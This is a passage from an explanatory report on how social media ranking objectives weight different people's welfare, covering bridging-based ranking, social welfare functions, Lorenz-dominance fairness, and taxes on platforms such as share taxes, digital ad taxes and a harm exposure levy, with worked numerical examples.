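### Who defines harm, and ranking by approval across groups

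Whoever chooses which harms count has interests of their own. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that internal documents contradict Facebook's claim that it never withheld changes to the feed because of their likely effect on one party. If a classifier finds more violations on one side, the company has to accept an unequal result or weaken the rule.

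Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern University that the team was wary of censorship concerns and didn't remove anything. Demotion differs from removal because anyone who wanted the posts could scroll down to them. But exposure still fell by 91%, so for most readers the demotion came close to removal. Iyer gave a better answer to the charge of social engineering when he told Hendrix that "Not making a choice is still a choice", because ranking political posts by engagement also rewards some kinds of speech over others.

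Bridging-based ranking tries to avoid defining harm at all. It favors posts that people from groups that usually disagree both approve of. X's Community Notes uses this idea to decide which notes to attach to posts, and Meta has used it for ranking comments. In a simple version, the score is the lower of the two groups' approval rates:

$$B(p)=\min(a_1,a_2)$$

Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, and 45% of each party approve of another. The first post has the higher average approval (50% to 45%), but the second has the higher bridging score (45 to 10). An author can't raise the score just by pleasing one side, which removes much of the reward for attacking the other.

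The Challenge's *Diverse Approval* ranker is the closest test of this approach, and it had the weakest effect on polarization of the five. A language model, rather than real users, rated each post from 1 to 5 as an average Republican and an average Democrat might see it, and the ranker accepted posts that got at least 3 from both perspectives. Stray and colleagues didn't systematically check these ratings, so the weak effect may be due to bad guesses about approval. Posts both parties like may also be too bland to change how anyone feels.

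Bridging also protects only the groups whose approval it counts. If 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans enjoy the joke about how Maria's neighbor speaks, the joke gets a bridging score of 60, higher than either post in the example. Counting the approval of people who share the neighbor's accent would lower the score, but the platform would first have to recognize that the joke is about them and then find enough of them among its users to ask.

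## Whose gains count when a ranking objective adds up engagement

The designers of a ranker that rewards approval across groups have to choose which groups count. A ranker that maximizes total engagement also gives some people more influence than others, although nobody has to specify who they are.

### The welfare weights behind a total

Economists use a social welfare function to combine many people's welfare, or how well off they are, into one number that a decision-maker can try to maximize. A common version multiplies each person's welfare by a welfare weight and adds up the results. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, recommend this approach for systems that affect people.

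A total of engagement has weights too. Let $e_i$ be user $i$'s engagement and $W_i$ the same user's welfare. If a new ranker changes each user's welfare by a small amount $\Delta W_i$, and engagement follows welfare, total engagement changes by about

$$\Delta E\approx\sum_i\frac{de_i}{dW_i}\,\Delta W_i$$

The implied welfare weight of user $i$ is therefore $de_i/dW_i$, the extra engagement they produce per unit of welfare gained. In this invented example, four users each gain one unit of welfare.

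| User | Usual minutes a day | Change in use | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user | 100 | +5% | 5 |
| Light user | 10 | +5% | 0.5 |
| Light user whose habits change easily | 10 | +30% | 3 |
| Light user who finds what they need and leaves | 10 | −10% | −1 |

The heavy user counts ten times as much as the first light user. If the ranker could make either the heavy user better off by 1 unit or the light user better off by 9, it would choose the heavy user, because that adds 5 minutes instead of 4.5. The last user has a negative weight, because helping them reduces engagement on the platform. People without accounts have a weight of zero. If a platform adds up advertising revenue instead of minutes, a person's weight also depends on how much advertisers will pay for their attention.

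These weights make sense only when engagement follows welfare, which it doesn't in quarrels like those that earned MSI points on Facebook.

*Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, uses Spotify to illustrate a similar problem in music streaming. Subscribers pay the same monthly price, but Spotify pools the money and divides it among artists in proportion to their streams. Suppose two people each pay $10, and one plays a pop star 900 times while the other plays a folk singer 100 times. Ignoring Spotify's own share, the pop star gets $18 and the folk singer gets $2, so $8 of the folk fan's money goes to an artist they never played.

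### When a sum and a logarithm disagree

Suppose a change to the ranker takes a heavy user from 100 to 105 minutes a day and a light user from 10 to 8. Total time rises by 3 minutes, so a platform that adds up minutes approves the change. Adding up the natural logarithms of the minutes gives the opposite answer:

$$\ln\frac{105}{100}+\ln\frac{8}{10}\approx0.05-0.22=-0.17$$

The logarithm compares percentage changes, and the light user's 20% loss is much bigger than the heavy user's 5% gain. One more minute counts $1/x$ for someone who already spends $x$ minutes, so the light user's minutes initially count ten times as much as the heavy user's.

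But both calculations count minutes, which aren't the same as welfare. If the heavy user spent the extra five minutes arguing, and the light user saved two minutes because a friend's message was at the top of the feed, the change hurt the heavy user and helped the light one. The logarithm also gives more weight to people who use the app very little, as if they were badly off. If the heavy user is lonely and the light user is busy and content, the extra weight goes to the person who needs help less.

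### Other ways to add up welfare

Suppose a platform did have a good measure of each person's welfare, $u_i$, which economists call utility. It could combine these utilities in several ways:

- A weighted sum, $\sum_i\omega_iu_i$, gives each person a fixed weight. A platform could use it to favor new users, for example.
- A concave function, $\sum_i\psi(u_i)$, uses a curve $\psi$ that flattens as it rises, such as the logarithm. A gain then counts for less the better off someone already is.
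- A generalized Gini function, $\sum_kg_ku_{(k)}$, sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the largest weight, $g_1$, to the person at the bottom, with $g_1\geq g_2\geq\dots\geq g_n\geq0$.
- A worst-off-first rule maximizes $\min_iu_i$. If two options tie, a stricter version called leximin compares the second-worst-off person, and so on.

*Policy Learning with $\alpha$-Expected Welfare* (2025) studies another option, which is to maximize the average welfare of a chosen share of the population, such as the worst-off 25%. It also compares how that 25% would fare under policies designed for larger shares, up to the whole population, so that a policymaker can see the trade-offs. The objective is a special case of the generalized Gini function that gives equal weight to everyone in the chosen share and zero weight to everyone else.

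The rules can disagree even about four people. The first row of this table shows their utilities under three rankers.

| Rule | Ranker A | Ranker B | Ranker C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 2, 6, 10, 22 | 4, 7, 9, 16 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | |
| Sum | 40 | 36 | 20 | A |
| Sum of logarithms | 7.88 | 8.30 | 6.44 | B |
| Generalized Gini with weights 4, 3, 2, 1 | 68 | 71 | 50 | B |
| Average of the worst-off half | 4 | 5.5 | 5 | B |
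| Worst-off first | 2 | 4 | 5 | C |

Ranker C shows the main drawback of the worst-off-first rule. Compared with B, it makes the worst-off person better off by 1 and the other three worse off by a total of 17.

A platform might use a concave function because it believes that a heavy user gets less good out of each extra minute, a factual claim that research could test. Or it might make the moral judgment that the same gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The formula can be the same in both cases, so it's worth stating which reason applies.

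### Choosing rankings by Lorenz dominance

*Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) applies concave functions to the gains of both the people who see recommendations and the people whose work is recommended. The aim is to help the worse off on each side without harming anyone needlessly.

Their test of fairness uses generalized Lorenz curves, which plot the running total of people's utilities, sorted from worst off to best off. Ranker B's running totals are 4, 11, 20 and 36. A fourth ranker, D, that gave utilities of 3, 7, 9 and 17 would have totals of 3, 10, 19 and 36. B's totals are never lower and sometimes higher, so B Lorenz-dominates D. B produces the same total welfare but gives more of it to the worst off. B doesn't dominate A, because A has the higher final total.

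Do and colleagues call a set of rankings fair if no alternative dominates it for one side while doing at least as well for the other. This leaves many fair options. To choose among them, a platform maximizes

$$(1-\kappa)\sum_{\text{users}}\psi(u_i)+\kappa\sum_{\text{producers}}\psi(u_j)$$

A user's utility is the value of each item to that user, multiplied by the attention the item gets at its place in the list and added up. A producer's utility is the total attention from all users. The platform chooses $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, to set how much producers count. It also chooses a number $\alpha$ for each side, which sets the shape of $\psi$:

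$$\psi(u)=\begin{cases}u^\alpha&\alpha>0\\\log u&\alpha=0\\-u^\alpha&\alpha<0\end{cases}$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is an ordinary sum. Lower values give more priority to the worse off, and as $\alpha$ falls toward minus infinity the result approaches leximin. Do and colleagues proved that the rankings are always fair by their definition if both sides have some weight and both values of $\alpha$ are below 1.

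A producer's utility depends on everyone's feed, so the platform can't find the best ranking for one user in isolation. The solution is to start with ordinary rankings, calculate everybody's utility, and then sort each feed again by

$$(1-\kappa)\,\psi'(u_i)\,\mu_{ij}+\kappa\,\psi'(u_j)$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is the item's value to the user and $\psi'$ is the slope of $\psi$. The platform blends the new rankings with the old ones, recalculates the utilities and repeats. This is the adjusted score again, with the producer as the only other person affected. The difference is that nobody sets individual welfare weights by hand, since they come from how well off each person currently is.

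For example, let $\psi$ be the logarithm and give both sides equal weight, so the factor of one half doesn't affect the order. A user with a utility of 10 could see a post worth 0.5 by an author who has 1,000 units of attention, or one worth 0.4 by an author who has 50. The first scores 0.5/10 + 1/1,000, or 0.051, and the second scores 0.4/10 + 1/50, or 0.06, so the less popular author's post ranks first. Once that author has 100 units of attention, the second post's score falls to 0.05 and the order reverses.

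Do and colleagues tested the method on the listening histories of about 1,900 users of the music service Last.fm, using the 2,500 most-played items. Giving producers more weight made attention more equal but lowered listeners' utility. At moderate and low levels of inequality, as measured by the Gini index, the method lowered listeners' utility less than three alternatives did. The comparison partly depends on the measure of inequality, because a method designed to reduce the standard deviation did best when the researchers used that measure instead.

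The drawback was much clearer in a second test, which used follower links between 13,000 Twitter users to recommend people who might follow each other. Everyone in this test is both a user and a recommended item. Moving from an ordinary sum ($\alpha=1$) to a strong preference for the worse off ($\alpha=-5$) raised the total utility of the worst-off 10% from 120 to 280, but lowered total utility for everyone from about 17,000 to 6,400. The other 90% lost roughly 67 units for every unit the worst-off 10% gained. Few people would accept that trade, though less extreme values of $\alpha$ reduce total utility less.

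Penalizing inequality directly can be even worse. Do and colleagues constructed a case in which increasing the penalty eventually drives everyone's utility to zero, because that outcome is perfectly equal. A concave function avoids this because its value never rises when someone is made worse off unless someone else benefits.

No users saw these rankings. The researchers estimated preferences from past data and treated the estimates as correct. They acknowledge that a real platform would have only proxies, such as clicks and likes, and would need to make sure these allow meaningful comparisons between people.

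### Counting creators, platforms and everyone else

Objectives that include several kinds of people are often called multi-stakeholder objectives. Milano and colleagues divide the stakeholders into users, providers, the platform itself and society. These categories overlap, since someone who reads posts may also write them, and readers and writers are all members of society. A platform that adds up the gains for each category separately may count some people twice.

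Accounts cause a similar problem, because a family may share one account and one person may have several. Splitting an hour evenly between two accounts doesn't change a plain sum of minutes, but it raises a sum of logarithms from 4.09 to 6.80. A platform that switches to a concave function therefore has a stronger reason to find out which accounts belong to the same person.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) treats ranking as a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In its main example, five users prefer one creator and three prefer another, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users quits. If the ranker gives everyone their favorite, the second creator quits and the three fans are left with the first. If it instead sends the second creator one of the five users who likes both creators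 almost equally, both stay.

Suppose five users favor one creator and three favor a second, who will quit unless one of the first creator's fans switches. Each user gets a utility of 1 from their favorite creator, and the second creator's fans would get 0.2 from the first. If the second creator quits, total utility is 5.6. If one user switches and gets 0.9 from the second creator, the total is 7.9. If that user would get only 0.4, switching still raises the total to 7.4, but the user loses 0.6 for the benefit of the others. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that a platform could limit how much any individual loses compared with a standard ranker. A limit of 0.3 would allow the first switch, in which the user loses 0.1, but not the second.

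In this example, users affect each other only by keeping creators in business. Boutilier and colleagues often assume that utilities contain no externalities, meaning that a user's utility doesn't depend on what others see. An insult that one user enjoys and another suffers from doesn't fit this assumption. They propose handling some wider effects with separate terms in the objective, such as a penalty when large groups never see each other's views on political issues. They wouldn't apply that penalty to fans of different kinds of music.

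*Fairness, Equality, and Power* goes further and describes a way to judge an algorithm by how it changes inequality across the whole population, including people it makes no decisions about. It also warns that treating groups equally can leave great inequality within each group. Giving men's and women's posts the same average reach, for instance, wouldn't help the many men and women whose posts nobody reads.

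### Reweighting users to influence creators

Even a platform that wants to maximize the ordinary sum of users' welfare may need to weight users unequally. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a simulation of five creators and five users, one of whom has tastes close to everyone else's. Total welfare would be highest if each creator served a different user, but two creators stayed with this central user, and another hovered between two other users and served both poorly. When the platform halved the reward for pleasing the central user, creators moved toward the neglected users.

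Yao and colleagues' general method repeatedly adjusts the weight $w$ of each user or group:

$$w_{\text{new}}\propto w_{\text{old}}\,e^{-\eta\bar u}$$

Here $\bar u$ is the group's average satisfaction and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If two groups start with equal weights and have satisfaction of 0.8 and 0.4, one adjustment with $\eta=0.5$ changes their weights to about 0.90 and 1.10. The gap between the weights keeps growing until creators respond or the weights reach a fixed limit. The platform uses these weights to correct for creators who don't know what smaller audiences want. They aren't moral weights, because the platform still values everyone's satisfaction equally.

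The team tested a version for three weeks on a large short-video platform. Each arm contained 3% of creators and 3% of users, and users saw only videos from creators in their own arm, so the new system couldn't affect the control group through creators. The platform normally showed people only the most relevant 1% of new videos, and the test relaxed this limit for groups with higher weights. Likes per view rose by 1.13% overall, and users watched videos on 0.71% more topics. Likes per view rose by 0.43% in the five largest groups and by 1.36% in the smallest groups, but the groups in between didn't follow a steady pattern.

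The experiment offers limited evidence about neglected users because the team measured a group's satisfaction by how its rate of likes had changed from the previous two days. A group that had been badly served for years, but whose rate of likes was steady, would get no special help. The gain in likes could also have come directly from showing people different videos, without creators changing what they made. Activity among popular creators rose from 0.2% below the control group in the first week to 0.48% above it in the third, which fits a gradual response, but Yao and colleagues don't give margins of error for these figures.

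### Working out weights from past decisions

A platform's decisions may reveal its welfare weights even if it has never stated them. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) developed a method for inferring such weights and tried it on PROGRESA, a Mexican program that gave cash to poor families.

PROGRESA ranked households by a poverty score. Its start date varied at random across villages, so the researchers could estimate how much different kinds of households gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance. They then looked for the welfare weights that would best explain the ranking, given those gains.

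The program ranked indigenous households 47% higher than otherwise similar ones, but indigenous households also benefited much more from the money. After accounting for this difference, Björkegren and colleagues found that the ranking implicitly gave a benefit 11.7% less weight if it went to an indigenous household. With equal weights, these households would have ranked even higher.

The same reasoning applies to feeds. Suppose a newcomer's post and an established author's post are equally valuable to viewers, and the ranker gives them the same score. If an extra view is worth three times as much to the newcomer as to the established author, the newcomer's implied welfare weight is a third of the established author's. Counting newcomers' views would not reveal this.

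Björkegren and colleagues' method needs a lot of data and randomized evidence about everyone who might receive the benefit, and platforms are unusually well placed to collect both. But it assumes that decision-makers place no value on outcomes the researcher leaves out, and the inferred weights may differ from the intended ones if decision-makers misjudged who would benefit. Measuring the benefits would be the hardest part for a platform. If a researcher measured them in minutes, a ranker that maximizes total minutes would appear to weight everyone equally, even though its weights per unit of welfare could be as unequal as those in the first table.

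### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Many economists doubt that anyone can say whether Maria gains more from a post than her cousin loses. People may use survey scales differently, so a 4 out of 5 from one person could mean the same as a 3 from another. Boutilier and colleagues note that economists often avoid this problem by measuring gains in money, but most feeds don't involve payments between users. Measuring gains in money would also give more influence to people who can pay more.

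Adding up the logarithms of people's utilities avoids part of the difficulty, because doubling the scale of one person's utility adds the same constant to the total for every option and so doesn't affect the choice. But the rule still assumes that a 5% gain matters equally for everybody. Percentages also require a meaningful zero, which is easy to identify for minutes but not for welfare.

A platform that refused to compare people and made only changes that leave nobody worse off would hardly ever change anything, because moving one post up moves another down. Keeping the current ranker also favors some people over others. Milano and colleagues similarly argue that when a system claims to serve only the user, other parties' interests usually enter anyway as unexplained biases, for example when an online shop promotes products that sell badly. So the difficulty of comparing people's welfare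 is a good reason to test several sets of weights and be cautious when they disagree, but it doesn't justify defaulting to the weights that engagement happens to produce.

### Who may choose the weights

Users who lose under a set of weights may reasonably ask who gave the platform the right to choose it. Boutilier and colleagues call this question the elephant in the room and leave it open. They cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that, outside simple cases, no method of combining preferences can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. A platform therefore can't justify its choice by claiming to use the one correct formula, although the theorem doesn't imply that all methods are equally bad.

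Facebook's staff discussed the subject too, in a note called *Distributive Justice at Facebook* that proposed a new way of thinking about producers and consumers of posts. The note is among the internal documents that Cameron and colleagues published. *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* argues that political philosophy needs new principles for how platforms should distribute attention, because theories of free expression don't provide enough guidance.

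Surveys can give outsiders a say. Björkegren and colleagues asked 315 Mexican residents which households should get priority, and the answers were mostly consistent with the program's implied weights, though the estimates were imprecise. A platform could run a similar survey, but it would have to include people who rarely or never use it. If it recruited respondents through the feed, heavy users, who already count the most, would be more likely to see the invitation.

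Every ranker has implied weights, so regulators can't forbid platforms to choose them. They could instead require platforms to estimate and publish the weights, so that people outside the companies could object.

### Envy and the wish to harm

Adding up welfare also requires deciding which satisfactions and disappointments count. Milano and colleagues discuss "dirty" preferences, which rest on mistakes or conflict with a person's other goals, such as a taste for sugary snacks in someone who wants to be healthy. One proposal is to count what people would want if they were well informed. Milano and colleagues doubt that recommender systems can infer this, partly because recommendations help shape what people want.

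A wish to hurt someone is a different problem, because it may be well informed. Suppose 30 people each gain 1 from a post mocking Maria's neighbor, and the neighbor loses 20. A sum of all gains and losses favors showing the post, by 30 to 20. A worst-off-first rule would probably protect the neighbor if she is among the worst off, but it may not if she is otherwise happy and successful. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a form of utilitarianism, argued for leaving out antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. The sum would then include only the neighbor's loss of 20.

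This rule would be hard to apply because a ranker can't distinguish laughter at the neighbor's humiliation from laughter at a clever pun. A platform could ignore predicted likes on posts that a classifier flags as attacks, but doing so would also exclude the pleasure people take in fair satire. The platform could reduce this error by applying the rule only to attacks on private individuals.

Envy is harder to exclude completely because it hurts the person who feels it. If Maria feels worse after seeing that her cousin's photo got 300 likes, her distress is a real loss of welfare, even if she has no right to her cousin getting fewer. A platform could count the distress but not any wish that her cousin had fewer likes. It might then hide the count in Maria's feed or show her fewer such photos, but her distress wouldn't be a reason to hide the photo from her cousin's other friends.

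## Taxing platforms compared with changing the ranking objective

A platform takes account of an effect on other users when that effect changes its profits. If Maria's comment brings her cousin back to Facebook, the cousin sees more ads, so Facebook has a reason to show Maria posts she is likely to comment on. If Maria reshares a joke that makes her neighbor miserable, and the neighbor has no account, Facebook loses nothing. Economists say a company internalizes the effects that change its profits. A government can use a tax to try to make it internalize the rest.

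### What a platform already counts

In the example at the start of the report, post A is worth 10 to the viewer and harms five other users by 1 each, while post B is worth 8 and benefits one other user by 1. Suppose the platform earns 1 cent for each unit of value to the viewer. It also gains or loses 0.2 cents for each unit that other users gain or lose, because they visit slightly more or less often. Showing A earns 9 cents and showing B earns 8.2 cents, so a platform that only maximizes its earnings shows A. It ranks the posts as if $\lambda$ were 0.2.

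The platform sometimes profits from the harm, because angry comments can also bring people back. If each unit of harm to others raised revenue by 0.2 cents, A would earn 11 cents.

Advertisers can push a platform to count more of the effects on other users. Kazemi and Mihalcea (2023), in *Misinformation as Information Pollution*, cite a report that Twitter lost half of its top 100 advertisers within about a month of Elon Musk's takeover, and some of them publicly mentioned concerns about looser moderation. In Germano and colleagues' model of sharing, a platform may give sharing less weight if advertisers dislike misinformation, but still more than the weight that would minimize misinformation. Advertisers are also protecting their brands, so they have little reason to object to a cruel joke that their customers enjoy.

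### Why the people affected rarely bargain

The economist Ronald Coase objected to Pigou's approach in a 1960 article. He argued that if bargaining costs nothing and the law clearly defines everyone's rights, people will agree on the option with the greatest total value without a tax. In the example, the viewer loses 2 from switching from A to B, and everyone else gains 6 in total. The others could pay the viewer 4, which would leave both sides better off. Adding a tax to that deal might push the outcome too far.

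Bargaining over a single post in a feed would take far more effort than the few cents at stake are worth. Six people would have to find out that the post was about to appear on one person's screen, then agree on who pays, and each would prefer that the others did. Payments could also make things worse, because more people would threaten to mock Maria's neighbor if they could earn money by agreeing not to.

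Large companies bargain with platforms. Advertisers can threaten to leave, and the chief executive of BuzzFeed emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about the 2018 ranking change. In the auction that Lee and Sundaram proposed, users would bid for one another's attention. This might make small deals cheap enough for ordinary users, but people without accounts presumably couldn't bid.

Coase's argument is therefore a better case for changing the ranker than for leaving feeds alone. The platform controls everyone's feed, so it can switch from A to B without negotiating with anyone, but each switch would cost it 0.8 cents.

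### When a tax and an adjusted score give the same ranking

A tax can make the switch profitable. The platform already counts 0.2 of each effect on other users, so the government needs to cover only the remaining 0.8. It charges the platform 4 cents for showing A, which harms five people, and pays it 0.8 cents for showing B. The platform now earns 5 cents from A and 9 cents from B, which match the posts' scores under the full Pigouvian adjustment ($\lambda=1$).

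In general, the charge for showing post $p$ to viewer $i$ is

$$t(i,p)=-\sum_{j\neq i}(\omega_j-\phi_j)\,e_j(i,p)$$

where $\phi_j$ (phi) is the amount the platform already gains when user $j$ gains one unit. A negative charge is a payment to the platform.

This tax produces the same ranking as the full adjustment under four conditions:

- The platform ranks posts to maximize profit.
- Its profit from each viewer rises and falls with the value that viewer gets.
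- The government and the platform use the same welfare weights and the same estimates of the effects.
- The charge varies with each post and viewer, as the effects do.

If the government overlooked the weight the platform already gives to effects on other users, it would charge 5 cents for A and pay 1 cent for B. Those effects would then count 1.2 times as much as effects on the viewer.

Only the difference between two posts' charges affects their order. A government that didn't want to pay platforms could charge 4.8 cents for A and nothing for B, and B would still be ahead by 4 cents. But the platform would earn 0.8 cents less per showing, so it might add more ads or leave a small market. If a tax charges every showing the same amount, the platform has no reason to change the order.

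### The tax on sharing

Nobody can calculate a separate charge for every showing, so Germano and colleagues propose a simpler tax on likes and shares, which they call highlights. In their model, the platform chooses $\eta$, the extra weight that a highlight gets in the ranking. They judge the outcome by

$$W_\psi(\eta)=\psi\,ENG(\eta)-(1-\psi)\,MIS(\eta)\,POL(\eta)$$

$ENG$ is engagement, the total number of clicks and highlights. $MIS$ is misinformation, the average distance from the truth, and $POL$ measures the distance between the items that the two political sides read. The number $\psi$, between 0 and 1, sets how much engagement counts, including any enjoyment users get from it.

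When readers with extreme views highlight more often, raising $\eta$ increases all three quantities. In one set of simulations, raising $\eta$ from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarization from 1.8 to 2.8, so their product rose from about 4.3 to 10.1. It is best to give highlights no extra weight if $\psi$ is close to 0, but the best $\eta$ is as large as possible if $\psi$ is close to 1, as it is for a platform that cares only about engagement.

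Intermediate values of $\psi$ are hard to interpret because $ENG$ is a total and the other two measures are averages. Suppose 5,000 readers produce 100 more highlights when $\eta$ rises to 100. At $\psi=0.5$, the gain of 100 outweighs the rise of 5.8 in the product, so the index favors the higher $\eta$. If we measured engagement per reader instead, the gain would be only 0.02 and the index would favor $\eta=0$. So $\psi=0.5$ doesn't mean that engagement and accuracy matter equally.

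The government charges the platform $\tau$ (tau) for each highlight. If $H$ is the number of highlights, the platform now maximizes

$$\Pi(\eta;\tau)=ENG(\eta)-\tau H(\eta)$$

Raising $\eta$ slightly brings in $dENG/d\eta$ more engagement but adds $\tau\,dH/d\eta$ to the tax bill. The platform stops where the two are equal:

$$\frac{dENG}{d\eta}=\tau\frac{dH}{d\eta}$$

If the government then raises $\tau$, the last increase in $\eta$ costs more than it brings in, so the platform lowers $\eta$. Differentiating the condition gives the size of the response:

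$$\frac{d\eta^*}{d\tau}=\frac{H'}{ENG''-\tau H''}$$

The primes mark derivatives with respect to $\eta$. $H'$ is positive because a higher $\eta$ produces more highlights. The denominator is negative if $\eta^*$ is a true maximum, so the platform's $\eta^*$ falls as the tax rises. Germano and colleagues conclude that misinformation and polarization fall as $\eta^*$ falls.

But their model doesn't have a maximum of this kind. As Germano and colleagues set up the choice, each reader clicks on exactly one item, so the number of clicks is always the number of readers, $N$. Engagement is therefore $N+H$, and the platform's objective becomes

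$$\Pi=N+(1-\tau)H(\eta)$$

If $\tau$ is below 1, the platform still gains from every highlight and keeps $\eta$ as high as possible. If $\tau$ is above 1, it loses money on every highlight and sets $\eta$ to zero. Suppose 5,000 readers produce 1,000 highlights at $\eta=0$ and 1,500 at $\eta=100$.

| Tax per highlight | Profit at η = 0 | Profit at η = 100 | Platform's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 6,500 | 100 |
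| 0.5 | 5,500 | 5,750 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 5,100 | 5,150 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 4,900 | 4,850 | 0 |

The tax lowers $\eta$ only once it is high enough, and then $\eta$ drops to zero. A government therefore couldn't use a moderate tax to get a moderate $\eta$.

The response becomes gradual if something else limits sharing. Suppose each unit increase in $\eta$ adds 10 highlights but drives away advertisers, at a total cost of $\eta^2/2$. The platform then chooses $\eta=10(1-\tau)$, which is 10 without a tax, 5 at a tax of 0.5 and zero at a tax of 1. Real platforms probably face costs like this, so a higher tax plausibly lowers $\eta$, but that conclusion depends on an assumption that the published model doesn't include.

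### What the result depends on

The case for the tax depends mainly on people with extreme views sharing more than others. Where everyone is equally likely to share, as may be true for hotel reviews or sports news, Germano and colleagues say no tax is needed. A tax high enough to change the ranking would do harm in those cases. They suggest taxing only highlights on subjects such as politics and health, but somebody would then have to classify posts by subject, which isn't necessary if all highlights are taxed.

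The model also holds the supply of news fixed. If publishers and parties became less negative when shares counted for less, the tax would do more good than the model predicts. The survey evidence on Facebook's 2018 change fits the model's prediction about extremism, but it doesn't test how a platform would respond to a tax.

A taxed platform can also change more than $\eta$. Germano and colleagues worry that it might personalize its rankings more, which increases polarization in their model, and they suggest that governments may need to regulate both. In the model, personalization increases engagement only by producing more highlights, so a tax above 1 would discourage personalization too. On a real platform, personalization can also keep people reading, and a tax on highlights wouldn't reduce that gain.

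The main results assume that an item's average rank falls linearly as its expected popularity rises, that news items are no more spread out than readers' own beliefs, and that the boundary between the two political sides is close to the truth. Germano and colleagues support the linear relationship with simulations, but acknowledge that the results may change if the boundary is far from the truth.

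### Taxing ads, shares or exposure to harm

Most proposals would tax advertising revenue instead. The economist Paul Romer wants a progressive tax. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, Acemoglu and Johnson argue for a tax because of the harm social media does. According to MIT Sloan, they propose a flat 50% tax on companies with more than $500 million a year in digital ad revenue. Meta was expected to take about 23% of a $600 billion market in 2024, so it would have owed roughly $69 billion.

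Popa-Wyatt (2026), in *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification*, argues that these taxes have the wrong target, because a platform that recommends more harmful content without earning more from ads pays no more tax. Popa-Wyatt proposes a Digital Harm Levy based on the Harmful Content Exposure Rate, the share of all impressions (showings of a post to a user) that fall into categories of harm chosen by an independent regulator.

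This table shows how each tax would affect the platform's earnings per 1,000 showings of three invented posts. The joke gets 20 shares, the flood warning 60 and the photo 5. For simplicity, the exposure tax is $4 per 1,000 harmful showings, and only the joke counts as harmful.

| Post | No tax | 50% tax on ad revenue | Tax of 5 cents a share | Tax on harmful exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel joke | $10 | $5 | $9 | $6 |
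| Flood warning | $8 | $4 | $5 | $8 |
| Holiday photo | $7 | $3.50 | $6.75 | $7 |

The tax on ad revenue leaves the order unchanged because it halves the earnings from every post. The share tax moves the flood warning to the bottom and leaves the joke on top. Only the exposure tax moves the joke below the other two. These results depend on the numbers, and the share tax would work better if people shared the joke more than the warning. The exposure tax would do nothing if the regulator's classifier missed the joke.

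Romer, Acemoglu and Johnson want an ad tax mainly to change how platforms earn money, rather than how they order posts. If a user brings in $10 from ads but would pay only $6 for a subscription, a 50% tax makes the subscription more profitable. According to Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax*, Romer hopes that revenue would then depend on "the sustained quality of content and user experience". A subscription weakens the incentive to keep people scrolling, but the subscriber may still enjoy jokes about the neighbor, who is still not the customer. A platform could therefore avoid the tax by charging for the same feed.

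Companies would find it hard to avoid an ad tax by moving their profits abroad. Romer explains in *FAQs on Targeted Digital Ad Tax* that revenue from an ad belongs to the place where the person who sees the ad lives.

A share tax is also easy to audit, since platforms already count shares. To reduce its tax, a platform could give shares less weight in its ranking, as Germano and colleagues intend. But it could also hide the share button, steer people toward copying links or taking screenshots, and rank posts by time spent instead, in which case the same angry posts might spread without taxable shares.

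The harm levy gives a platform more useful ways to reduce its bill, such as demoting harmful posts or slowing down posts that are starting to go viral. But because the levy taxes the share of impressions that are harmful, a platform can also reduce its bill by adding harmless ones. A platform with 10 million harmful impressions out of 1 billion has an exposure rate of 1%. If it adds a billion harmless impressions, perhaps by showing shorter videos, the rate falls to 0.5% even though users see just as many harmful posts. Taxing the number of harmful impressions would close that loophole, but platforms could still move harmful posts into places the regulator can't measure. Kazemi and Mihalcea note that nobody outside an encrypted chat can review what people send there.

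Counting exposures is also a crude way to measure harm to the target. A post revealing where the neighbor walks her dog may harm her more when one stalker sees it than a rude joke about her does when a thousand people see it, yet the levy would charge a thousand times more for the joke.

Popa-Wyatt compares the levy to Britain's tax on sugary drinks, which led manufacturers to change their recipes. Harm is harder to measure than sugar, because people disagree about which jokes, for example, are harmful. The closest public measure Popa-Wyatt found is YouTube's estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos. The harm taxed by the levy would be harder to measure than that, because Popa-Wyatt and Deshmukh, in *Polluter Pays*, want the levy to cover posts that are legal but harmful. Classifier errors would make a platform's tax too high or too low, and platforms would have a financial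 reason to demote harmless posts that the classifier labels harmful because of their dialect.

### The taxes that exist

Maryland passed the first US state tax on digital advertising in 2021. It applied to companies with more than $100 million in worldwide revenue and at least $1 million in digital ad revenue from Maryland. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 10%, with the highest rate for companies with at least $15 billion in worldwide revenue. Maryland expected to raise about $250 million a year for schools, according to ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026).

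On August 14, 2026, the Maryland Tax Court ruled against the state's digital ad tax in cases brought by Apple, Google and Peacock TV, and ordered refunds. The court found that the tax broke a federal law against taxing online commerce when similar offline services go untaxed, since print and billboard ads were exempt. It also objected to basing the rate on worldwide revenue rather than revenue in Maryland. *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (Morrow, 2026) reports that the state's comptroller intends to appeal.

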